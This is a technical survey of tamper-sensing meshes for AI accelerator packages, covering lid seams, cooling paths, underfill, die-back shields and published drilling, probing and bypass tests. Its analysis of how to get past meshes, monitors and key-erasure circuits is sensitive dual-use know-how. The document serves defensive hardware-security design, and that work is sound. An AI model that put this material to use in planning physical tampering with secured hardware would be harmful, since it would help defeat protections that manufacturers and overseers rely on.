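A factory has to mount the dies before closing the package, so the mesh needs at least two pieces. The joint between them is an obvious place to attack. An intruder could try to slide a thin tool through the adhesive or lift the lid while keeping the circuit connected. The traces should cross the joint at many points around the whole edge to prevent this.

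Manufacturers can make these connections in several ways:

- Conductive adhesive is a resin filled with metal particles. The ordinary kind conducts in every direction, so the factory has to apply separate dots to keep neighboring traces from shorting.
- Anisotropic adhesive conducts in only one direction. Pressing two contacts together traps particles between them, while the particles elsewhere stay too far apart to conduct.
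- Solder balls make a strong metal joint. Farooq and colleagues warn that the balls can collapse and touch their neighbors when both surfaces are ceramic.
- Sintering fuses metal powder into a solid joint below the metal's melting point. IBM's later patent suggests it for joining the lid cover to the lid ring.

Farooq and colleagues describe a more elaborate joint. The lid has a foot around its edge, which the factory solders to the substrate with small fillets (wedges of solder in the corner between the two surfaces) on both the inner and outer sides. Each inner fillet lies opposite the gap between two outer ones, so a probe that slipped between the outer fillets and through the foot would hit an inner one. The fillets are narrow so that damaging one noticeably changes the circuit's resistance. A thin layer of insulating adhesive fills the space under the foot.

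The same idea would work with adhesive. A package the size of the MI300X has a perimeter of about 300 mm, enough for a row of 750 contacts that are 200 µm wide with 200 µm gaps. A second row would cover the gaps. If the adhesive is 50 µm thick, any thicker tool would have to cut into the ring or the substrate, where it would meet more traces. The shaft of an ordinary probing needle is about ten times as thick as the adhesive. A well-made seam could therefore be at least as hard to get through as the lid above it.

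Keeping the seam intact for years may be harder than making it secure. The package bends and expands each time the accelerator heats up, and a cracked joint would trigger the monitor just as a cut trace would. An organic substrate expands by about 15 parts per million per degree, and an aluminum nitride lid by about 4.5. If both warmed by 70 degrees, the substrate would grow about 28 µm more than the lid between the center and each edge, more than half the thickness of a 50 µm joint. IBM's later design has the advantage of a laminate ring, which expands at nearly the same rate as the substrate. If only the lid cover were ceramic, the mismatch would move to the joint between the cover and the ring.

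Warping is already a problem in large packages, even without a mesh. Wccftech relays reports that NVIDIA's first design for Rubin Ultra, which had two heat spreaders, warped too much in high-volume production and that the company switched to a single spreader. SemiAnalysis saw severe warping in a test package that Intel exhibited, though it was 240 mm square, far larger than any current accelerator.

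A joint's resistance can also drift slowly without the joint breaking. Suppose one loop of the mesh crossed the seam 50 times and each joint gained 10 milliohms as it aged. The loop's resistance would rise by half an ohm, as much as adding 9 mm of 20 µm trace. Comparing neighboring loops would cancel the drift they share. The monitor could also update its reference values slowly, but then an attacker might escape notice by making changes slowly enough.

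George and colleagues add sensors made of conductive pillars, which stand in an adhesive next to the die, inside the protected space. A magnetic field can form the pillars by pulling metal particles into columns, whose exact arrangement is random. The die measures the pillars' impedance and compares it with a stored fingerprint. Taking the package apart would break some pillars, and an attacker could hardly rebuild them to match the fingerprint.

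Separate pieces called edge caps also protect the seam from the outside. They press against some of the ring frame's vias, which are exposed on its outer surface. Traces on the caps connect these vias into a circuit around the package. Removing a cap breaks the circuit, which the die detects. Coolant can flow through channels in the caps, but the sides of an accelerator package are too small and too far from the dies for this to remove much of the heat.

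Whichever joint the factory uses, it can test the finished mesh only after sealing the package. If the joint is bad, the factory may then lose all the dies inside.

### Putting the boundary outside the cooler

If the mesh surrounds the cooler as well as the package, heat leaves in the coolant and doesn't have to cross the sensing layers. The mesh could have any number of layers, with ordinary resin between them. The pipes would be the weak points. Carrying away 2,300 watts in water that warms by 10°C takes about 3.3 liters per minute. At a flow speed of 2 meters per second, the inlet and outlet would each have to be about 6 mm wide, a hundred times the width of the holes that a fine mesh can detect.

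Petrie and Aarne suggest covering such openings with a layer that lets the coolant through but blocks tools. For air cooling, they propose a metal-coated foam with no straight path through it. Radio waves inside the enclosure would sense the foam's shape, so cutting it would set off the alarm. For liquid cooling, it would help to put a bend in the pipe and to place the inlet and outlet far from the dies.

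They also describe a closed loop, in which coolant circulates entirely inside the enclosure and passes its heat to a second liquid through the enclosure's wall. This needs no openings for coolant, but the heat again has to cross the sensing layer, this time over a much larger area. With 2,300 watts spread over 200 cm², the temperature drop across a plain 20 µm resin film would be about 6 degrees, and vias could reduce it further. The pump would also be inside the enclosure, where nobody could repair it without triggering the tamper response.

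New cooling designs might shrink this arrangement to the size of a package. TrendForce's *NVIDIA Rubin GPU Liquid Cooling Revolution* describes lids with built-in coolant channels, which the industry is developing as conventional liquid cooling nears its limits. Lee says the channels proposed for Rubin Ultra are 0.1 mm wide. A mesh over the outside of such a lid would enclose both the cooler and the dies, and the lid would need only two openings for coolant. But channels this narrow clog easily, and if nobody could open the lid to clear them, a blockage would mean replacing the whole accelerator.

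The industry may instead remove the lid. Tom's Hardware reported in August that large cloud companies are considering Rubin GPUs without lids, because a cold plate cools the dies better when it touches them directly. TweakTown lists the same benefit for a possible NVIDIA design with neither substrate nor lid. A mesh could then go on the underside of the cold plate, but the data center's owner may buy the plate from a different company and replace it during the accelerator's life. The accelerator's manufacturer would therefore have to supply the cold plate and seal it permanently to the package.

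## Can underfill, molding compound or the back of the die carry the sensor?

Underfill is a resin that fills the gaps beneath the dies, and molding compound, a hard resin packed with silica particles, often surrounds their sides. An attacker who enters from the edge has to dig through one or both, so a sensor there would be useful. But both flow into place as liquids, so a factory can't easily put a patterned mesh inside them.

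### Underfill

A factory usually adds underfill after soldering the die to the substrate. A nozzle lays resin along the edge of the die, capillary action draws it into the gap underneath, and heat hardens it. The gap is only tens of micrometers high and filled with solder bumps. An 800 mm² die could have about 320,000 bumps at a spacing of 50 µm. A loose mesh would have to fit around every bump without touching any, and nothing would hold it in place while the resin flowed. Metal particles would flow more easily but could short the bumps. George and colleagues' pillars of metal particles avoid this problem because they stand beside the die.

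The designer could instead put traces on the two surfaces that the resin touches, the front of the die and the top of the interposer. Raised traces would slow the resin down. In a simple model that treats the gap as two flat plates, resin travels a distance L in a time

t = 3ηL²/(γh cos θ),

where η is the resin's viscosity, γ its surface tension, h the height of the gap and θ the angle at which the resin meets the surface. Traces 5 µm thick on both surfaces would narrow a 30 µm gap to 20 µm, and filling it would take half as long again. Air could also get trapped beside the traces. *Toward Digital Twins in 3D IC Packaging* (2026) lists underfill voids among the hidden defects that manufacturers try to predict before inspection. Traces buried flush with the surface would avoid both problems.

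Traces above and below the resin would still leave the sides of the gap open. A fence of spare solder bumps around the edge of the die could close those sides, with short traces joining the bumps into one zigzag circuit. IBM's fence for a stack of dies runs through bumps in this way. With bumps 25 µm wide and 25 µm apart, each row around an 800 mm² die would take about 2,300 bumps, less than 1% of the total. A tool thin enough to enter a 30 µm gap might slip between two bumps in a single row. A second row behind the spaces in the first would force the tool to cut into a bump. The cut might not go all the way through, so the monitor circuit should measure resistance as well as continuity.

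Electrodes could also sense the resin itself. Underfill has a permittivity roughly 3.5 times that of air, so digging it out lowers the capacitance between electrodes on either side. Two facing electrodes 100 µm square and 30 µm apart would have a capacitance of about 10 femtofarads with resin between them and 3 with air. A monitor with the 1 femtofarad resolution that Immler and colleagues aimed for could detect a hole in the resin about 40 µm wide. Electrodes of this size don't fit between the bumps under a die, but they could form a border around it.

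Damp air would slowly raise these capacitance readings, because resins absorb water, which has a permittivity about 80 times that of air. Comparing neighboring electrodes would cancel much of this drift, but not all of it, because moisture enters from the edges first. An attacker could also restore most of the original reading by refilling a hole with similar resin while the power was off.

No one seems to have published a test of either kind of tamper sensor in an underfilled gap. The fence is the more familiar structure, because manufacturers already wire bumps into chains to look for cracked solder joints. A roadmap by the Thales engineer Candaele in *Electronic Packaging and Interconnect Tool Box for Secured Smart Systems Packaging* lists underfill among future protective technologies but doesn't describe a sensor in the underfill.

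The closest thing to a sensing resin is ChaXa, from the French research institute CEA-Leti. It covers the chip with a layer of ferrite particles, a magnetic ceramic. According to CEA-Leti's *Highly secure packaging for off-the-shelf & future ICs*, an active probe sends a signal through the layer to a passive probe, and any distortion of the layer changes the received signal. CEA-Leti's *Integrated circuits get two in one protection against hardware attacks* reports that the layer also weakens the chip's own emissions, which makes eavesdropping harder.

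Many ferrites conduct electricity poorly, so a manufacturer might be able to mix the particles into underfill without shorting the bumps. But magnetic material around the bumps would raise their inductance, and an accelerator's power supply can tolerate very little added inductance. Magnetic fields from more than a thousand amperes of changing current would also interfere with the probes' signal. ChaXa looks more suitable for a small security chip than for the gap under a compute die.

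### Molding compound and bond wires

Molding compound is easier to use because a factory can build a mesh on its surface. Candaele describes a package that begins as a disk of molding compound with bare chips embedded in it. The factory then adds thin wiring layers across the chips and the compound between them. One test version includes a mesh and a thin shield in these layers, while another has lines and spaces as fine as 10 µm. A single-layer mesh that fine would be certain to detect a 30 µm hole. Thales had built prototypes and was testing their function and reliability, but Candaele reports no attacks on them.

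Manufacturers commonly mold an accelerator's compute dies and memory stacks into one block and grind its top flat. A mesh built across that surface would cover both the dies and the gaps between them. The mesh's insulation would have to be very thin, because 5 µm of polymer would make the compute dies about 18 degrees hotter at 2,300 watts. The same thickness of silicon dioxide would make them about 5 degrees hotter.

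*Embedded Package Security Tamper Mesh* (Buer and Kaufmann, 2014), a Broadcom patent, puts the sensor inside the molding compound. It uses an older kind of package, in which the die lies face up and thin bond wires arc from pads near its edge down to the substrate. Some of these wires carry sensitive signals. Extra wires run from pads further in on the die, over the signal wires, to points further out on the substrate, forming a cage. Traces on the die and the substrate join the extra wires into a zigzag circuit, and a monitor circuit detects any cut or short in it.

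In one example, the cage's pads are 30 µm wide and its wires 23 µm thick, leaving 37 µm between neighboring protective wires. The signal wire runs below that space, so an attacker looking from above would see gaps of only about 7 µm on either side of it. Buer and Kaufmann also describe two protective circuits with opposite polarities whose wires swap places along the cage, which makes them hard to bridge. The cage can stay active when the rest of the chip is off.

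Bond wires protect only the sides, so the patent adds other parts for the top and bottom. A second die carrying a mesh can sit on top of the first, with its own bond wires running down on all sides. Alternatively, a small circuit board with a mesh can rest on a ring of solder balls. A mesh in the substrate covers the bottom. The patent gives no test results for these parts.

The cage doesn't transfer directly to an accelerator, because the accelerator's dies face down and send their signals through bumps underneath, leaving no signal wires to surround. A designer could run protective wires from the back of each die to the substrate, but the wires would rise above the surface that has to touch the cooler. Compute dies and memory stacks also sit too close together to leave much room for wire loops between them. The mesh die would be easier to adapt, since it would essentially be a silicon plate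 between the compute die and the cooler.

### A mesh on the back of the die

The back of a face-down die is bare silicon, which infrared light can pass through. In *Si Substrate Backside*, Nagata and Miki (2024) touched the back of a test chip with a needle, applied high-voltage pulses to cause errors in its encryption circuit, and used the errors to work out all 16 bytes of the key. If the circuit is unprotected, an attacker can also find the key without causing errors, by recording the voltage on the back about 10,000 times. An attacker who reaches the back of a compute die might therefore not need to cut into it.

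CEA-Leti's *Shielding chip backsides from physical attacks* (2017) describes a shield that the institute built for the back of the die. A metal serpentine runs between two polymer layers, and vias through the silicon connect it to the front of the chip, where a circuit can measure its resistance. Beneath the serpentine, deep cavities in the silicon are lined with metal, which blocks infrared light, and plugged with polymer. The cavities weaken the die so that it breaks if an attacker grinds the back away. A thick outer layer resists ion beams and also blocks infrared.

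Borel, Deschaseaux and colleagues (2017) presented *Backside Shield against Physical Attacks for Secure ICs* at a packaging conference. CEA-Leti made a test device with metal pads on one side and a shield on the other, then attacked it with ion beams, milling, chemicals and lasers. The institute reported that the shield was effective.

The design would be hard to use on an accelerator. Two 10 µm polymer layers would add about 70 degrees at 2,300 watts, not counting the plugged cavities and the outer layer. A die with deliberate weak points would also have to survive the pressure of a cold plate and years of heating and cooling. If it cracked in normal use, the owner would lose a working accelerator.

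A later CEA-Leti paper, *A Novel Structure for Backside Protection Against Physical Attacks on Secure Chips*, proposes applying the same elements to a whole package, so that chips with no security features of their own could share one shield. The idea is still only a concept, but it would suit an accelerator, whose maker buys its memory from other companies.

### Kobe University's buried meander

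The best-documented sensor on the back of a die comes from Kobe University and its partners. In *Si-Backside Protection Circuits Against Physical Security Attacks on Flip-Chip Devices* (2020), Miki, Nagata and colleagues ground a finished wafer down to 40 µm and etched a winding groove into its back. They insulated the groove with oxide and filled it with copper. The copper trace is 15 µm wide and 10 µm thick, with 10 µm gaps, and covers a 4 by 3 mm chip. Vias through the silicon connect the trace to the front.

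The detector has three transistors and a latch, a circuit that stores one bit. It sends less than 150 nanoamperes through the trace. If the trace breaks, the current stops, the voltage rises to the supply level and the latch records an attack. A second copper pattern beside the trace stays at the supply voltage, so a careless attempt to bridge the trace would touch this pattern and also trigger the latch.

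In the tests, the detector raised the alarm as soon as a green laser cut the trace. The copper also hindered attacks that don't cut anything. A needle on the bare silicon picked up a clear signal from the encryption circuit, but on the copper that signal had about 1/400 of the power. Infrared light aimed at a copper stripe had no effect on the circuits below, but an 8 µm spot aimed at a gap got through, so designers would have to place sensitive circuits under the stripes.

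Miki and colleagues give the size overhead as 0.0025%, which is the detector's 300 µm² divided by the chip's 12 mm². The figure does not count the extra manufacturing steps, which include thinning the wafer, etching it twice and plating it with copper. The vias take no additional area because they sit under existing connection pads, but a designer has to plan for them.

The detector itself should work on a much larger die. Over 800 mm², the trace would be about 32 meters long, with a resistance of roughly 3,700 ohms, up from about 55 ohms on the test chip. At 150 nanoamperes, the resistance would have to exceed 3 megaohms to raise the voltage by half a volt, so ordinary heating could not set off the latch. For the same reason, the detector misses partial cuts. By the 2w + s rule, only a hole at least 40 µm wide is certain to break the trace.

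The test chip gives little idea of how the structure would behave in an accelerator. Its encryption circuit drew 21.6 milliamperes, while each die in a two-die, 1,500-ampere package draws around 700 amperes. Thin silicon spreads heat sideways less well, so busy parts of the die would run hotter, although the copper would carry some heat away. Large dies are also harder to handle at a thickness of 40 µm. Nagata and Miki say that designers of the most advanced chips want to use the same surface for power wiring, and they have studied structures that could serve both purposes.

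The detector doesn't work while the power is off. It would find a broken trace at the next startup, and Miki and colleagues argue that this is enough because the attacks they consider require a running chip. Their argument is weaker if the attacker owns the accelerator, because an owner could cut the trace with the power off, repair it at leisure and then switch the machine back on.

Kobe's newer design puts the trace in a separate piece of silicon bonded to the back of the circuit. In the sample that Nagata and Miki show, the circuit is 20 µm thick and the added piece 375 µm. The bonded stack is thick enough to handle normally, and the thin circuit would probably break if someone tried to separate the two. The added piece replaces silicon that an ordinary die would have anyway, so it should obstruct heat very little.

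This version could also sense an approaching tool. The sides of the copper stripes form a capacitor, which the circuit repeatedly charges and then drains at a constant rate. A comparator produces pulses whose number depends on the capacitance. A nearby object changes the count, and cutting the trace drops it to its minimum. Nagata and Miki illustrate this with simulated waveforms, not measurements. In an accelerator, a metal cold plate would sit directly above the sensor and hide any tool on the plate's far side. The sensor would probably detect the plate's removal, even for routine maintenance.

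### Connecting the back to the front

A mesh on the back of the die needs a connection to the monitor circuit on the front. In Cryptography Research's patent *Packaging techniques for backside mesh connectivity*, bond wires run from pads on the back of the die to the substrate. Traces in the substrate lead to solder bumps under the die, which complete the path to the front. This design avoids vias through the silicon, which the patent describes as costly and not widely available. According to the patent, thinning the die to make room for vias would also shorten the path for an attacker's ion beam.

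A circuit on the front of the die can then measure the impedance of a mesh on each side and compare the results with stored values. In one version, the back carries six metal resistors, and the circuit blocks cryptographic operations if their resistance changes too much. Another version derives a key from one or both meshes. Cryptography Research presents these as designs and gives no measurements.

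In an accelerator, the bond wires would face the same obstacles as Broadcom's cage. On AMD's MI455X they would also have to land on another die, because the compute dies sit on top of larger ones. Vias are less unusual in an accelerator than in the patent's setting, since memory stacks already depend on them. Kobe's approach therefore looks more practical, provided the compute die can be thin enough. Either approach protects only the die that carries the mesh, so the memory wires beside it would need another sensor.

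### Sensing through the power network

Some researchers have tried to detect tampering without adding any traces. Mosavirik and Tajik's *BackMon* relies on a slight change in the impedance of a chip's power network when the cooler is removed, even though no wire connects the two. Circuits on the chip draw a test current to measure the impedance at a series of frequencies, as in ChipletQuake, the method for checking interposer links. *BackMon* uses 157 frequencies between 100 Hz and 1 GHz, and the chip compares the resulting profile with one stored earlier.

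Mosavirik and Tajik tested the method on a 16-nanometer AMD reconfigurable chip on a small commercial board. They switched off its fan, then removed the fan, the finned heat sink and finally the heat spreader, recording 110 profiles at each stage. They repeated this at −5, 5, 25 and 45 °C. Every stage was distinguishable from the untouched board at frequencies between 100 kHz and 10 MHz. At 25 °C, two sets of measurements of the untouched board differed by up to 2.12 milliohms, so the alarm threshold must be higher than that.

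Much of the signal may come from heat. Switching off the fan changed the profile even though nothing had moved, and Mosavirik and Tajik attribute part of the effect to the chip getting hotter. An accelerator's temperature also changes with its workload, so a monitor would need reference profiles for many temperatures. The differences were smaller at 45 °C than at −5 °C, and accelerators run much hotter than either.

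The power network of an accelerator also has a far lower impedance. To keep the voltage from shifting by more than 40 millivolts when the current changes by 1,500 amperes, the impedance has to be about 27 microohms. The measuring circuit in the BackMon experiments resolves steps of 1 milliohm, almost 40 times as large. An accelerator could use its own computing circuits to draw a much larger test current, but even at 100 amperes, a 1% change in impedance would shift the voltage by only 27 microvolts.

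A scan takes seconds and works only with the power on. Mosavirik and Tajik expect the method to detect someone polishing the silicon, but could not test this because they had no polishing machine. They removed whole components, so their tests are little evidence that it would detect a narrow hole drilled through a cold plate that stays in place.

ChipletQuake checks neighboring dies. Besides the altered links, Monfared and colleagues detected a hidden malicious circuit in an encryption unit on the next die. They could also tell apart two layouts of the same design on a die further away. For each check, the verifier can choose a random combination of frequencies, current-drawing circuits and sensors, so an attacker can't simply replay an old answer.

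The test chip has several dies and HBM, which makes its structure the closest of these devices to an accelerator's. But Monfared and colleagues made every change by reprogramming the chip. The method may be more useful for detecting a swapped or modified die than for detecting a drill.

### A photonic layer

*Goos-Hänchen-Shift Photonic Sensor* (Hasan and ElKabbash, 2026) proposes using light instead. A small laser inside the package shines at an angle onto a thin transparent layer near the surface, and the light reflects to an array of detectors. The reflected beam lands slightly to one side of where a simple mirror would send it, an effect called the Goos-Hänchen shift. The shift depends on the layer's thickness, so scraping material off the layer moves the beam.

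Hasan and ElKabbash have simulated the sensor but not built it. In their simulations, each nanometer removed from a layer less than 250 nm thick moved the beam by 5.3 nm. If the detectors can locate the beam to within about 150 nm, the sensor would detect the loss of about 28 nm of material. Realistic changes in temperature, laser wavelength and beam angle made little difference. The signal would be hard to fake because the detectors record the shape of the whole beam.

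Drilling through the layer would be much harder to detect than stripping it all off. In the simulations, narrow holes have to go deeper than wide ones to cross a given threshold. Removing all 250 nm of the layer under the beam would shift the beam by about 1.3 µm. If the shift shrinks in proportion to the damaged area, a 50 µm hole in a spot 1 mm wide would shift the beam by only about 3 nm. To catch that hole, the spots would have to be about 150 µm wide, and covering one 55 cm² face of a package would take roughly 300,000 of them.

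The simulated reflection also depends on air on the outer side of the layer. A cold plate pressed against the layer would change the reflection, so the sensor would have to go on parts of the package that the cooler doesn't touch, or behind another transparent layer, which would obstruct heat.

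## How well do meshes withstand drilling and bypass?

Most of the public evidence comes from researchers who attacked meshes they had built. Immler and colleagues drilled holes in their battery-free capacitive cover and tried to repair some of them. Götte and Scheuermann touched probes to circuit-board meshes and soldered onto them while monitoring the meshes with time-domain reflectometry (TDR). Both groups tested prototypes, and their results may not apply to typical commercial meshes, because the cover's 100 µm traces are much finer than the features of 0.5 mm or more that jaseg found in most devices.

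### Drilling the capacitive cover

Immler and colleagues drilled with an ordinary rotary tool mounted in a stand. They could see everything the monitor measured and switch off its checks one at a time. To study any hole that cut an electrode, they had to switch off the continuity check, which would have detected the attack by itself.

The device derives its key from 128 differential readings, which they then compared before and after drilling. They started most tests with a fresh cover. They averaged 200 measurements to remove noise, which makes the damage look smaller than it would to an attacker with noisy readings.

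| Hole | Electrodes cut | Repair | Key readings changed, out of 128 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 mm, near the start of a transmitting electrode | 1 transmitting, 1 receiving | None | 127 |
| 0.3 mm, at the center of a transmitting electrode | 1 transmitting, 1 receiving | None | 47 |
| Two of 0.3 mm | 2 transmitting, 1 receiving | None | Almost all |
| 0.33 mm, across two receiving electrodes | 1 transmitting, 2 receiving | None | All shifted severely |
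| 0.33 mm, enlarging the first hole | 2 transmitting, 1 receiving | None | No count given |
| 5 mm | 2 transmitting, 2 receiving | All four reconnected | 18 |
| 0.3 mm | 1 transmitting, 1 receiving | Both reconnected | 8 |

A hole upsets readings across the mesh because each electrode contributes to many of them. The 16 transmitting electrodes form 8 pairs, and each pair produces one reading at each of the 16 receiving electrodes. Cutting a transmitting electrode therefore upsets the 16 readings of its pair, and cutting a receiving electrode upsets 8, one for each pair. A single 0.3 mm hole cuts at least one electrode of each kind. Since one reading belongs to both groups, the hole upsets at least 16 + 8 − 1 = 23 readings.

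The first two holes in the table cut the same number of electrodes, but the first did much wider damage. Immler and colleagues attribute this to the cut-off pieces of electrode, which were no longer properly grounded and disturbed the readings around them.

Enlarging the first hole cut the other transmitting electrode in the same pair. With both halves of the pair damaged in the same way, the largest shift fell from more than 130 femtofarads to just under 53, which is still about eight times the width of the intervals used to convert readings into a key. The separate check on absolute capacitance also detected the damage, as it did in the other six tests.

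### How much of the key one hole destroys

Immler and colleagues put the min-entropy of each reading at 3.46 bits. Min-entropy measures how hard a value is to guess when the attacker tries the most likely value first. The 23 lost readings therefore have about 80 bits in total, which an attacker would still have to guess even after reading all the others.

Trying 2⁸⁰ combinations would take about 38,000 years at an assumed trillion guesses a second. An owner with a large cluster of accelerators might guess a thousand times faster, which would cut the time to about 38 years. Eighty bits is also well short of the 128 bits that designers usually aim for.

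The real figure may be lower still. Immler and colleagues also estimated that, with slightly coarser intervals, a missing reading retains about 3.1 bits of uncertainty when the attacker knows its neighbors. That would reduce the loss from one hole to roughly 70 bits, and the error-correcting code would also correct a few wrong guesses. So the continuity and capacitance checks have to provide part of the protection, even in a design that derives its key from the mesh.

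### Repaired holes

The 5 mm hole was large enough for a probe that picks up a chip's electromagnetic emissions. Immler and colleagues made this attack easier than it would be in practice. They opened the chip's package before assembling the device, left out the heat sink that would have been in the way, and reconnected the two receiving electrodes from the inside before fitting the cover. After the repairs, 18 readings were still wrong. To correct them, an attacker would have to guess about 62 bits, which would take 53 days at a trillion guesses a second.

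The repaired 0.3 mm hole left only 8 wrong readings, or about 28 bits, which an ordinary computer could guess. The researchers had chosen the hole's position using the cover's actual capacitance values, which an outsider would not know. They also could not say how an attacker would use such a small hole to compromise the system, and certification schemes don't count a hole by itself as an attack.

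In both cases the absolute capacitances still differed markedly from those of an intact cover. This matters most for the small hole, which the key readings alone detect by only a small margin. The error-correcting code has to tolerate the readings spoiled by temperature drift, typically fewer than three to five, and the small hole spoiled only eight. An accelerator's larger temperature differences might require a code that corrects enough errors to hide the repaired hole.

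Aging seems to be a smaller problem for the cover itself. Immler and colleagues repeatedly dried covers at 110 °C and exposed them to humid air at 90 °C. Most readings returned to within about 0.4 femtofarads of their original values. The exceptions came from the folded flaps, which were not glued down and moved as the material expanded. A package mesh would be bonded in place, but the seam between the lid and the substrate would be under similar stress.

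These results come from one drilling test of each kind, run by the cover's designers, who needed several attempts for some of them. The tests show that a single small hole does widespread damage, but they are too few to give a detection rate for skilled repairs.

The group also left some attacks untested. They could not try patching a hole with a matching piece from another cover because their laser was unsuitable for cutting the material. They expected such a patch to be noticeable because covers differed between manufacturers and even between batches from the same manufacturer. They conceded that their materials ought to be harder to repair, and suggested embedding random particles in the insulator or using special materials for the electrodes.

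### Probing and soldering on a TDR mesh

Unlike drilling, which removes material, a bypass usually adds some, because the attacker has to attach something to a trace before cutting it. In *High Fidelity Security Mesh Monitoring using Low-Cost, Embedded Time Domain Reflectometry*, Götte and Scheuermann tested this kind of tampering by touching the mesh with an oscilloscope probe and by attaching very fine wires by hand (micro-soldering). Their classifier, the software that looks for changes in the signal echoes, missed none of the attacks.

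Götte and Scheuermann's published files cover about 120 labeled specimens, but that is not the number of attacks. Even if the researchers had attacked every specimen once and detected every attack, the true miss rate could be as high as 2.5% at the 95% confidence level. The paper's abstract gives no false alarm rate. The two rates depend on each other, because a classifier with a low enough threshold would catch every attack but also raise a false alarm whenever the room warmed up.

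The tests also provide little evidence of how quickly the mesh could detect an attack. Each series of measurements consists of 12 sets of averages and standard deviations, and the laboratory software saved one about every 30 seconds. A soldered wire stays in place long enough for such a measurement, but a brief touch might not. A product would need a faster cycle with less averaging, which would probably make the classifier less reliable.

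The raw data is public, so outsiders can check the analysis. In March 2026, the International Association for Cryptologic Research, which publishes the journal, gave the files a badge certifying that they work. An independent attack on the meshes would be stronger evidence. Hackaday reports that bypassing the system would take great skill and custom equipment, and that Götte and Scheuermann never meant to make bypassing it impossible.

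### What each measurement leaves open

A monitor measures only one or more electrical values of the mesh, and it accepts anything that reproduces them closely enough. How hard a mesh is to bypass therefore depends largely on how many values an attacker has to match, how closely, and whether the attacker can find out what they are.

A loop is easiest to imitate when its monitor checks only total resistance, because an attacker can replace the loop with a single matched resistor. Dividing the mesh into 16 loops gives the attacker 16 resistances to match, and finer traces make the physical work harder, but each resistance is still easy to measure.

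Small capacitances are harder to copy because measuring them changes them. Immler and colleagues note that even the best fine probes add more than 20 femtofarads, about three times the width of the intervals they use to convert capacitances into a key. A repair wire also adds stray capacitance. An attacker would have to get most of 128 readings right, and would have to remove part of the grounded shield to reach the electrodes, which disturbs the readings further.

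The group also tried to read the values by X-ray, without touching the cover. The images showed the mesh in three dimensions through the copper shield, but not the slight roughness and unevenness that determine the capacitances. Each value also depends on 1,800 crossings, so errors in measuring them would add up. A better machine might reveal more detail. Because the layout was already clear, a designer should assume that the attacker knows where every trace runs.

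If the monitor uses TDR, the attacker also has to reproduce the mesh's original echoes. At a resolution of 1.5 cm, the monitor can distinguish about 100 segments of a 1.5-meter loop. A bypass that removed 14 cm of trace would make all echoes from beyond the bypass arrive almost 2 nanoseconds early, nearly ten times the monitor's time resolution.

Very short repairs are harder for TDR to detect. Suppose a wire with an impedance of 100 ohms replaces part of a 50-ohm trace. The echoes from its two ends have opposite signs and partly cancel when they arrive close together. For a pulse that rises in 200 picoseconds, a 5 mm wire would reflect about 11% of the pulse, a 0.5 mm wire about 1%, and a 50 µm wire about 0.1%. Temperature changes might hide the 0.1% reflection. A fine package mesh would therefore need a faster-rising pulse than a circuit-board mesh to detect repairs on the scale of its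 traces.

Combining differential and absolute measurements closes some of these gaps. In the drilling tests, a symmetrical cut was partly hidden in the differential readings but not in the absolute ones. Immler and colleagues consider it practically impossible to design an attack that evades both at once. Their evidence supports this for the repairs they tried, which were all done by hand.

### Attacks on the monitor circuit

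An attacker who can reach the monitor circuit or the tamper response doesn't have to defeat the mesh itself. The attacker could make the monitor report an intact mesh, or block the signal to erase the keys. In older battery-powered designs, according to Immler and colleagues, tampering with traces on the circuit board could be enough to defeat the security mechanism. In their own design, the attacker would probably have to get into the chip that measures the mesh, because the same chip derives the key.

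The researchers acknowledge that the chip then needs its own protection, because someone who knew exactly where to drill might reach it and extract its raw measurements. They propose adding light, voltage and pressure sensors inside the enclosure, along with brittle connections, so that an attacker who got through the cover would have to disable those as well.

The tamper response also needs energy. In *Can't touch this*, a talk on a different HSM design, Götte and Scheuermann describe HSMs as destroying their contents when they lose power. This prevents an attacker from disabling the alarm by unplugging the device. But the device must still finish erasing after losing power, and its memory must not retain traces of the old data. Immler and colleagues leave both requirements to the designer of the protected system.

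Erasing a key takes little energy. A circuit that drew 1 milliwatt for 1 millisecond would use 1 microjoule. A capacitor of about 3 microfarads could supply this while its voltage fell from 1.2 to 0.9 volts, and small ceramic capacitors with that capacitance are common. Blowing thousands of fuses or damaging a die would take far more energy, so the energy store would have to be larger and would itself need to sit behind the mesh.

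How quickly a mesh detects a drill depends on how its monitor takes measurements. Thales specifies a detection time below 100 microseconds for its resistance sensor. A drill advancing at 10 mm per second would move less than 1 µm in that time. The capacitive prototype needs about 240 microseconds per reading, so taking all 128 differential readings one after another would require about 31 milliseconds, and the same drill would advance about 0.3 mm.

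That delay hardly matters in an enclosure whose circuit board is 7.4 mm below the surface. In a package with the mesh 50 µm above a die, the drill would reach the silicon before the scan finished. Stealing a key takes much longer than the scan, so a slow monitor could still erase the key in time, provided the drill did not first destroy the monitor or cut its connection to the key. Adding a fast continuity check to the slower measurements would reduce this risk.

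### What would carry over to an accelerator package

None of these tests involved an accelerator package, and there appears to be no published attack test on one with a mesh. Any conclusion about these packages is therefore an inference from tests on larger, cooler devices.

A single hole should still affect many readings in a finer mesh, because the readings share electrodes regardless of the electrodes' size. With 20 µm lines and spaces in the same pattern, a 60 µm hole would cut one transmitting and one receiving electrode, as a 300 µm hole did in the cover. Each crossing would have a twenty-fifth of the area, but 25 times as many would fit in the same space, so the capacitance between two electrodes would stay about the same.

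Repairing such a mesh by hand would be much harder. The gap between traces would be narrower than many human hairs, and the mesh might lie within 100 µm of a die, leaving almost no room to work behind it. However, a focused ion beam machine can work at this scale. Finer traces would stop someone with a drill and a soldering iron, but they would probably only slow down a well-equipped laboratory.

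The short distances also help the attacker because they leave little space for the second layer of sensors that Immler and colleagues wanted inside their enclosure.

The biggest difference is that the cover Immler and colleagues drilled was an unbroken sheet, whereas a mesh in a package may need thousands of openings for power, signals and heat. A hole drilled through an opening would not change any of the readings used in their tests if it cut no electrode and left the surrounding shield intact. Their results therefore apply best to the edges of a package and to areas without openings. Above the compute dies, they would apply only to a mesh that needed no thermal vias, such as one in silicon or aluminum nitride.

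Putting the monitor on a compute die would remove the exposed wiring between separate chips, but an attacker could still reach the monitor. The voltage pulses that Nagata and Miki used to cause errors in an encryption circuit might also disturb a monitor. The designer could put copies of the monitor on several dies and place each one beneath an unbroken part of the mesh.

A monitor without a battery would have to detect at startup whether the owner had cut and repaired the mesh while the power was off. In the cover tests, a careful repair left only eight key readings wrong, so this check would need a second kind of measurement.

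### Practice on spare units

An owner of thousands of accelerators could open some of them to learn how to defeat the mesh. Immler and colleagues expect that even an attack on their cover would take more than one device, because the attacker would need to work out the method before trying it on the real target. *Anti-Tamper Radio meets Reconfigurable Intelligent Surface for System-Level Tamper Detection* (2025) similarly warns that a determined attacker might build a copy of the space protected by a radio-wave sensor and study how the sensor reacts.

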